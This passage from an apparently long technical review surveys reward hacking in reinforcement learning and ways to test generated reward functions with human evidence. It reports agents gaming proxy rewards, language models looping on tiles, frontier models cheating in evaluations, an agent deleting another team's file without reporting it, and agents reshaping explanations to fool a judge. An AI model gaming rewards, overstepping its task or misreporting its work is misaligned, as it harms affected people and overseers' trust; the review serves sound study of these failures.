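| Wrong concept: a different quantity stands in for the right one | High average speed instead of short journeys | A bat close to the key instead of a bat on the player's route | 3 of 4 |
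| Wrong scope: the right quantity, measured in too small an area | Speed measured only near a junction | Monsters counted in only half of the level | 1 of 1 |

Nine cases are too few to say which type of error is worst. The type still matters, because methods that adjust only weights, such as self-alignment in *PCGRLLM* and the fitting procedure of Zeng and colleagues, cannot fix other kinds of error.

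### A pass with a weak agent

In one of the traffic tasks, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and the agent controls some of the cars. The true reward depends on journey times, and the proxy is average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while those with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

In a made-up example, twenty cars drive along the highway at 30 metres per second, and one car waits to join. If it merges, everyone drives at 28, so the average is 28. If it stops for good, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, average speed, even though the waiting car never completes its trip.

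In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Someone who had tested the speed reward with a small network would have seen cars merging as intended and approved it. *EvoNav* screens its rewards in this way, using a small policy in place of the full one.

Network size is only one kind of capability, and a reward that passes when the agent gets a bigger network can still fail when the agent trains for longer. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky flying, and the true reward rose at first and then fell during training. They still list this proxy as harmless, apparently because the true reward did not fall with network size. In traffic control, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same, so the training curve would have looked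 normal.

A pass in a short run applies only to the agent tested, with its network, controls and amount of training. It doesn't carry over to a stronger agent, so someone has to check the behaviour again after full training.

Pan and colleagues tried to automate that second look. They took a small agent with acceptable behaviour as a trusted reference and measured how differently other agents acted in the same situations. The agent from a probe run could serve as this reference. None of their detectors worked reliably. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing gives 50 percent. One detector scored 89 percent on a traffic task but 45 percent on the pandemic task, and every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks. Detection is hard because an agent that is better than the reference also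 acts differently from it.

More capability did not always do harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

### Why almost any imperfect reward can go wrong

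Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on a proxy at all. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under two rewards. The rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other.

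Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point under the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot simply picks which rooms to clean, because it never puts any two of the eight possible choices in the wrong order.

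This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen, which gives it a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Another policy cleans the attic a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing, so it gets 0.25 under both rewards. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, even though its true return is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the policy's action probabilities will raise one return and lower the other. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that do well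 on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, because small changes are still possible.

If the set contains a finite number of policies that don't all behave alike, every reward has at least one imperfect but non-trivial proxy that is unhackable. Every check here compares a finite number of policies or rollouts. If a judge ranks five racing agents and the reward reverses none of those rankings, the reward is unhackable relative to those five, assuming the judge is right. But training then searches a continuous range of policies, where, by the theorem, a reversal exists unless the reward orders all policies correctly.

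*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to the smallest possible set of policies: a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This is much weaker than a guarantee over all policies, but it covers the two that matter most if people would otherwise use the reference policy.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will lead to a reversal or that the damage will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts cases where the true reward rises as the proxy falls, as well as the reverse, so a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change, even though no dishwashing robot will find that policy. They still conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating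 the trained policy before deployment.

### A good proxy for familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition that fits practice better. People choose a proxy because it tracks what they want across the behaviour they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. The definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's.

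Poor performance is not always reward hacking. Training on the reverse of the true reward produces terrible behaviour, but nobody would call that reward a proxy. A mediocre agent has not hacked its reward if it still does better than the base policy.

In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the proxy reward had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even where hacking occurred. The correlation was higher for agents at the very start of training than for fully trained ones, so a check on early behaviour makes the proxy look better than it is.

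The correlation alone gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when an agent moves away from the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Here χ² measures how much the agent's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. It is 0 if they are the same and grows quickly if the agent often reaches states or takes actions that are rare under the base policy. The square root accounts for the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. That part averages out under the base policy, but an agent can seek out states and actions where it is high.

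With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the agent may have made things worse. Like EPIC's regret bound, this bound is nearly useless when the data come from random play. An agent that spends all its time on steps that make up a millionth of random play has a χ² of about a million. The proxy gain would then have to exceed 600 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement.

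Laidlaw and colleagues use this reasoning to justify penalising an agent for straying from the base policy during training. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising χ² divergence prevented hacking better than that penalty in four realistic settings, including traffic control and language-model training. For generated rewards, this is a reason to use a competent base policy, perhaps an agent from a probe run whose behaviour a person has approved. However, the penalty also keeps the agent from moving far from what that person has already seen.

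### When the judge's rating keeps rising

A language model can also serve as the reward itself, by comparing an agent's outputs throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models this way to write short stories. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and a judge model picked the better one. The researchers also trained a larger judge on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and kept it out of the policy's training as a reference.

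In one run, the policy and its judge each had 4 billion parameters. The table gives Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so ratings can be compared only within a row. The last column converts each row's change into the chance that a story from step 460 beats one from step 320.

| Judge | Rating at step 320 | Rating at step 460 | Chance that the later story wins |
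|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used in training | 1,808 | 1,972 | 72% |
| Reference | 803 | 502 | 15% |

The training judge's ratings of the stories kept rising, with no sign of the large decline in the reference's ratings. A short run that ended at step 320 would have missed the decline entirely.

The reference is also a learned judge. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 percent of pairs of human-written stories, but there is no evidence on how well it matches human taste for stories from late in training. Its ratings also fluctuate, falling from 577 at step 450 to 502 ten steps later. A fall of 300 points is large even compared with that fluctuation, but it comes from a single run.

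The decline came at different times for different policies. With the same kind of judge, the reference rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while the ratings of the two smallest policies were still near their peaks at the end. As in the traffic task, a test length that is safe for a small model can be too long for a large one.

The study is also relevant to checks that rank recorded rollouts. Raychev and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with the reference on a fixed set of human-written stories, then used the judges for training. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight comparisons they produced policies with a lower peak rating than judges that answered directly. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause of the lower ratings. In a separate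 experiment, training with a judge that was 79.2 percent accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 percent accurate.

In one run with a direct-answer judge, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated point opened with the same line. A person would notice this repetition at once, but even the reference missed it.

### Language models that write graders

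Developers now train language models with many kinds of automatic grader, some of them written by language models. In Feng, Wang and colleagues' *RLAR* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 chooses a grader for each question from a growing library. If the library has no suitable grader, the agent downloads a published reward model or writes a Python program, such as one that extracts the final answer to a maths problem and compares it with the correct one.

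A new grader has to pass a check before it enters the library. For programs, the system analyses the code and runs it. For downloaded models, it compares the description it has written with the original documentation. Neither check tests whether the highest-scoring answers are good, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that inflated claims in a repository's documentation could fool the system.

The graders worked well all the same. The table shows average scores over tests of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation.

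| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Graders designed by people | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 scores every answer | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| *RLAR* | 41.7 | 47.2 |

In this comparison, GPT-5 builds the graders, supplies reference answers where the data lack them, and also scores the conversation test and half of the translation test. The models trained directly on GPT-5's scores did best on conversation, which would be expected if they had learned to produce outputs that GPT-5 scores highly. For Qwen3-8B, their outputs were also about 48 percent longer than those of the model trained with *RLAR*. The mathematics and programming scores are more reliable evidence because they are based on exact answers and test programs.

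The experiment also produced a clear case of gaming. Training with each of three published reward models lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a set of school maths problems from 32 percent to zero, while training with *RLAR* raised it to 93.7 percent. The instructions required the answer after four hash signs, but the model had learned to put every answer in a box, as another set of problems required. The reward models apparently failed to distinguish the two formats. A short probe that measured exact matches would have revealed the fault, but the researchers found its cause only when they read the answers.

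Program-based graders also have blind spots. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a grader that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a guess with an invented justification.

### The boat race again

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a small grid version of the boat race into text for language-model agents. An agent earns visible reward by entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score records its progress round the track. The prompt shows the grid and the possible moves but not the aim.

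Before training, four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly on both measures and showed no sign of gaming. Training on the visible reward taught them to game it by stepping onto one arrow tile, stepping back and repeating. The table compares the two largest of these models with two bigger ones that had no training on the task. The best possible hidden score is around 50.

| Agent | Visible reward | Hidden score |
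|---|---:|---:|
| 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained | about 22 | near 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, untrained | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| The same model, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |

The trained models shuffled between two tiles while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps, yet they earned almost the same visible reward, so comparing returns does not reveal the difference. Stating the aim helped the Instruct model considerably, but it still fell well short of full laps, so an unclear task explains only part of the failure.

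A longer probe would not have led to better behaviour here. The models found the two-tile trick at once. Since it earned more reward than their other attempts, training reinforced it before they ever tried a lap. A moderate reward for extra randomness made no difference, and a larger one made the models' outputs incoherent. In a related task, Çağatan and Zhao found that prompts encouraging exploration only delayed the problem.

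They also found the opposite error, a good score that came from a misunderstanding. In another task, a safe agent must not avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. A judge that saw only the route would have credited the model with accepting shutdown, but the written reasoning revealed the mistake.

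An agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence when the judge that reads it also supplies part of the reward. If the judge subtracts points for suspicious explanations, the agent can raise its return by changing how it explains itself. At least one check should stay out of the reward, as Raychev and colleagues did with their reference judge.

### How often current models cheat

Gaming is still common in finished models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports it in all of the institute's capability tests. CyberScoop adds that models' tendency to cheat was unrelated to their capability, and that the researchers suspect training methods instead. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues, but they trained agents of different strength on the same faulty reward, while the institute compared finished models whose developers had used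 different rewards and safeguards. Better training may have offset the effect of greater ability.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. These rates are averages over scenarios, so 8 percent could mean a small risk in every scenario or constant cheating in two of the 25. Someone who plans to let a model write and test reward functions would need to know which of these is the case.

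In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of build files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A success metric that counted free space would have given this run the maximum score.

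## Adding evidence of what people intended

A reward function that measures only free space will reward an agent for deleting another team's file, so a person has to supply the rule against doing that. People can do this by ranking rollouts, commenting on them, checking the success metric, building test cases or answering questions about the task. These methods differ a good deal in how much time they take and which mistakes they catch.

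### Choosing rewards with the help of a ranking

The trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of rollouts matches a judge's, also works with a person as the judge. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether it helps people choose between reward functions. They gave 11 people with reinforcement learning experience a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid world. The participants studied 12 rollouts ranked by an expert's supposed preference, then made 12 choices between two reward functions, four with each of three kinds of help.

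| Information shown | Better reward chosen |
|---|---:|
| The two reward functions | 65% |
| The functions and their coefficients | 93% |
| The same, with a plot of the rankings | 95% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, and without the coefficient more than half of the participants did no better than that.

However, the researchers used a metric in place of a real expert. They ranked the rollouts by the number of steps without hunger, and used the same metric to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the coefficient when the ranking is right, but it did not test whether a person's ranking would be right. The choices between rewards were also clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per episode, while those trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52.

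A follow-up study used a real person's preferences. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and picked the better landing in each pair. Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 practitioners to tune the game's eight reward weights to match those choices. Everyone saw 15 of the pairs and the return of each clip under the current weights. Six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for agents trained on the other five's (p = 0.042).

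That 20 percent has a standard error of 20 points. With five participants, this can only happen if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more success in that group would have cut the gap by about half.

Tuning required no training runs, but it was still laborious. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

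Someone also has to rank the rollouts. In the grid world, Muslimani and colleagues calculated coefficients for 54 reward functions from small sets of rollouts and compared them with coefficients from 1,200 rollouts. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 for sets of 12, 0.93 for sets of 25 and 0.98 for sets of 100. A dozen rollouts can therefore be enough to roughly order the reward functions in a very simple environment. But the small and large sets came from the same mix of agents, so the test provides little evidence about behaviour that none of those agents showed.

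### Comments on trained agents

People who only rank rollouts can't say what is wrong with the worse one. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) lets them describe the problem in their own words. GPT-4 writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the user watches videos of the result and writes a comment. GPT-4 then uses the comment to revise the code, which the user never sees.

A success rate can hide an ambiguity in the instruction even when people judge the results. In one example, the instruction was to make a four-legged robot called Ant lie down. After watching the trained robot, the user said its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next agent did this. In the main experiments, the researchers had counted 98 of 100 rollouts of this task as successes, presumably because they accepted either position.

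Comments also helped with stacking cubes. When GPT-4 was given an example of expert code, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent. Without the example, the gains were smaller. The researchers wrote the comments themselves and tested three reward functions per condition. They compared the revisions with the first version, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts. Each comment requires a new training run, which took between half an hour and ten hours on these robot tasks.

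*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses human feedback in a much larger search. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in each of seven generations, and an agent trains on each function. Ten evaluators then each compare 20 pairs of video clips and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. The system converts their choices into Elo ratings. GPT-4 receives the ticked comments when it changes a successful function or combines two.

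This comes to 200 comparisons per generation. The clips last 30 to 40 seconds, so watching them one after another takes about four hours. Training one generation for the driving task took much longer, about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

To see what the human evaluators added, Hazra and colleagues also ran the search without them, using a hand-written success metric and training statistics instead. They did the same with Eureka. A new group of evaluators then compared the best agents.

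| Task | *REvolve*, people / automatic | Eureka, people / automatic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driving | 1,575 / 1,529 | 1,499 / 1,411 |
| Running humanoid | 1,586 / 1,514 | 1,557 / 1,434 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 1,594 / 1,524 | 1,522 / 1,443 |

Human feedback did better in all six comparisons. The gaps in Elo rating correspond to a preference of 57 to 67 percent, although Elo ratings can understate a difference if each agent takes part in only a few comparisons. With human feedback, *REvolve* also scored higher on the hand-written metrics than the version that used those metrics to guide its search. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback was too sparse, since for the humanoid it was mainly speed. They ran each search with only two random seeds.

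Tick boxes are quick to use, but an evaluator can only report problems the researchers thought to list. Free-form comments avoid this limit but are harder to combine across ten people. Ma and colleagues also note that the work grows with the number of agents to watch.

### Testing the success metric

A person only has to write a success metric once, and a program can then apply it to every agent. But metrics are also hard to write, and the one for the dungeon needs testing.

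For stories about monsters, Baek and colleagues' printed formula divides the number of required monsters the player meets by the number required. It doesn't penalize monsters that aren't required, yet in their worked example a scorpion that isn't required lowers the score to 0.67. That figure fits a different rule, which checks whether the level matches the story for each of the three monster types. The level matches on the bat and on the spider, which is absent from both, but not on the scorpion, so it scores two out of three.

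| Monsters met in a playable level | Printed formula | Share of types that match |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bat | 1 | 1 |
| Bat and scorpion | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bat, scorpion and spider | 1 | 0.33 |
| None | 0 | 0.67 |

The published results suggest that the program used the second rule. Each average for the bat story covers 150 levels, 30 from each of five runs. Under the printed formula every level scores 0 or 1, so each average must be a multiple of 1/150, such as 0.007 or 0.013. Baek and colleagues report averages of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.011, which are impossible under that formula but possible if levels are scored in thirds. Levels without a route to the door presumably score 0, since many averages are close to zero.

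The second rule penalises stray monsters, as the task prompt asks, but it gives an empty level the same score as a level with one extra scorpion. In a search guided by these scores, an agent that removes every monster would rank as high as one that nearly gets the story right.

The pseudo-code contains two more loopholes. It pools the monsters along the routes to all the keys, so a level can get a full score when one key lies beyond the bat and another lies in the open, even though the player can take the second key and never meet the bat. It also ignores walls when it checks for monsters near the route, so a bat sealed behind a wall can count as met. A person could find either loophole by drawing one small level and running the metric on it.

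### Hand-made test rollouts

A person can test a reward function in the same way by constructing a few rollouts, writing down how they should rank, and calculating their returns to see whether the order matches. A useful set includes a success, a near miss, a known exploit and a run in which the agent does nothing.

For the bat story, suppose each rollout lasts 768 steps and starts from an open level with a player, a key and a door, but no monsters. The key is at least five tiles from both the player and the door, so the printed reward function's distance bonuses don't apply. The third column below gives the return under that function, and the last gives the return if the 5-point bonuses for a first scorpion and a first spider become 5-point penalties. These returns are undiscounted. A real test should use the discount factor from training and place the tiles at similar times, since otherwise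 the timing could change the order of the returns.

| Rollout | Expected place | Printed function | With penalties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success: bat beside the route | 1 | 7,685 | 7,685 |
| Near miss: bat and scorpion beside the route | 2 | 7,690 | 7,680 |
| Exploit: one of each monster, sealed in a corner | 3 (tie) | 7,695 | 7,675 |
| Idle: no changes | 3 (tie) | 7,680 | 7,680 |

The printed function ranks the exploit first and the success third. Its ranking matches the expected order on two pairs and reverses it on three, and the sixth pair is tied in the expected order. The alignment coefficient is therefore (2 − 3)/√(5 × 6) = −0.18. With the penalties, four pairs match and none are reversed. Each ranking ties one pair that the other does not, so the coefficient is 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8.

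The idle run earns 7,680 points from the bonus given at every step, only 5 fewer than the whole story earns. This is harmless while all episodes have the same length, but in a task that ends on success, the agent would earn more points by delaying success.

The repaired function still fails on a fifth rollout, in which the agent seals a single bat in a corner. Both versions of the function return 7,685, the same as for the success. Neither measures the route, so no choice of weights could separate the two levels. The first four rollouts didn't reveal this because none had a lone bat in the wrong place.

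These tests need only a few thousand calls to the reward function and no training. They are easy to make in a grid world, where a person can place tiles by hand. For a robot task, a person could steer the robot through the task or reuse recordings of agents that failed in earlier runs.

### Eight checks from autonomous driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks that a person can apply to a reward function. Failing any of the first four indicates a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

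| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a method instead of an outcome? | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
| Mismatched preferences | Does it reverse an order that people agree on? | The level with every monster beats the level with only a bat |
| Risk tolerance | How much risk does it make worthwhile? | Driving beats staying parked despite a 10 percent risk of a crash |
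| Loopholes | Does it encourage a bad habit that trained agents show? | A bonus for each step forward leads to circling |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | The printed dungeon function ignores the player's route |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same thing? | A second key loses one bonus and also brings a penalty |
| Trial and error | Did someone adjust it just to make agents perform better? | Raising the bat bonus until bats appear |
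| Incomplete description | Does the write-up cover everything that defines the problem? | A paper omits the discount factor |

For risk tolerance, one finds the probability of a crash at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

p = (success − parked) / (success − crash).

For the reward in the parked-car example, p is one in six. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, driving is still worthwhile under this reward even with a crash about every 60 kilometres. Most people can see that this is too many crashes, although they might struggle to say whether −50 is a sensible return for a crash.

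Knox and colleagues applied the checks to rewards from 19 papers on autonomous driving. Most of the rewards failed the tests in the first three checks. At least 13 papers used reward shaping, such as rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or passing other vehicles. The work took time, and for ten of the papers it usually involved detailed correspondence with the authors.

The warning about trial and error applies to most systems that revise generated rewards, because they change the code based on how well agents perform. Knox and colleagues would allow this only to improve how the reward measures outcomes or to tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true one. Language models usually write outcome terms and shaping terms into one function, which makes this distinction hard to apply.

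*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes checking for unintended incentives by hand as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It proposes automatic validation, starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios. Such programs could supply many more test cases than a person could invent, but someone would still have to decide which outcome is better in each.

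### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward that passes every test may still fail in a situation nobody tested. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues suggest treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, and the reward favours dirt paths over grass. She never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that optimises the reward as written may drive straight through it.

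Write w̃ for the weights that Alice wrote and w for the weights she might have intended. Let φ(w̃) be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, such as the number of grass squares crossed. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

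P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and β reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

Suppose she could have written only two rewards, one that makes the robot avoid grass and one that makes it cross four squares of it, and she wrote the first. If each square of grass is worth either −1 or +1 to her, with equal probability beforehand, and β is 1, the probability that she dislikes grass rises to 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98 percent. But the probability that lava is harmful doesn't change, because the training environment has no lava and the robot would cross zero lava squares under either reward.

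The robot can take this uncertainty into account when it plans. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, and the direct route takes five steps, two of them across lava, while a detour around the lava takes nine. If there is a 50 percent chance that it also loses 10 points per lava square, it loses an average of 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points on the direct route and 9 on the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a risk-averse planner and report that their approach substantially outperforms a literal reading of the reward.

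The calculation is hard on larger tasks, because computing Z(w) requires working out what the robot would do under every reward that Alice could have written. The researchers approximate it by sampling rewards or by treating the robot's behaviour under the written reward as a set of demonstrations. A cautious robot may also avoid new things that are harmless, such as sand.

Generated rewards need a separate source of evidence about what people intended, because a language model that misread the story may write a reward that produces the wrong behaviour even in training. If a person watches the trained agent and approves of its behaviour, that approval can serve the same purpose as Alice's choice. Approving its behaviour in 20 levels with bats, keys and doors provides evidence about those tiles. If none of the levels contained treasure, the approval is not evidence about treasure, and someone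 should check the agent's behaviour again before using the reward for a story that involves it.

### Asking before writing the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a robot that is unsure of its reward can also ask for help. For generated rewards, asking before any training saves the most time. A user can answer "Which way up should the robot lie?" in seconds, but the user of *Text2Reward* discovered the ambiguity only after a training run.

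Inverse reward design also offers a way to choose the questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of possible true rewards for which approximate Bayesian inference is feasible. The set could be ten reward functions that a language model wrote for the same story. Suppose all ten penalise surplus keys, but five reward a bat anywhere in the level and five reward only a bat near the route. A question about surplus keys would not separate them, but asking whether the player has to pass close to the bat would rule out half.

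It is better to show the person a level with a walled-off bat and ask whether the level is acceptable than to ask "Should the level contain a bat?", because the answer to that question is yes under both interpretations. The person can judge the example level without knowing what a reward function is.

A model can only ask about ambiguities that it detects. If all ten drafts reward a bat anywhere, they give the model no reason to ask whether the person intended that, so this method can also miss a misreading that all the drafts share. The person therefore needs to contribute some test cases without waiting for the model to ask.

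### What human evidence misses

People can judge only what they see, and short clips seldom show rare faults. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once an hour, a 35-second clip has about a 1 percent chance of showing it. In *REvolve*, 200 comparisons among 16 new agents give each agent about 25 clips, so the evaluators would have roughly a one in five chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Video also leaves out things like wear on a robot's motors.

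Ma and colleagues note that users often refine their idea of a good agent only after seeing several. The person who asked the robot to lie down may not have cared whether it lay on its front or its back until it rolled onto its back. Earlier rankings and test cases may then describe a task the person no longer has in mind.

The people who give feedback are often not the people the agent will affect. The researchers themselves supplied the comments in *Text2Reward* and Gran Turismo, and the preferences in Lunar Lander. For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators among those with a stake in the reward. A passenger who is late and a cyclist in the next lane could reasonably disagree about which of two drives was better.
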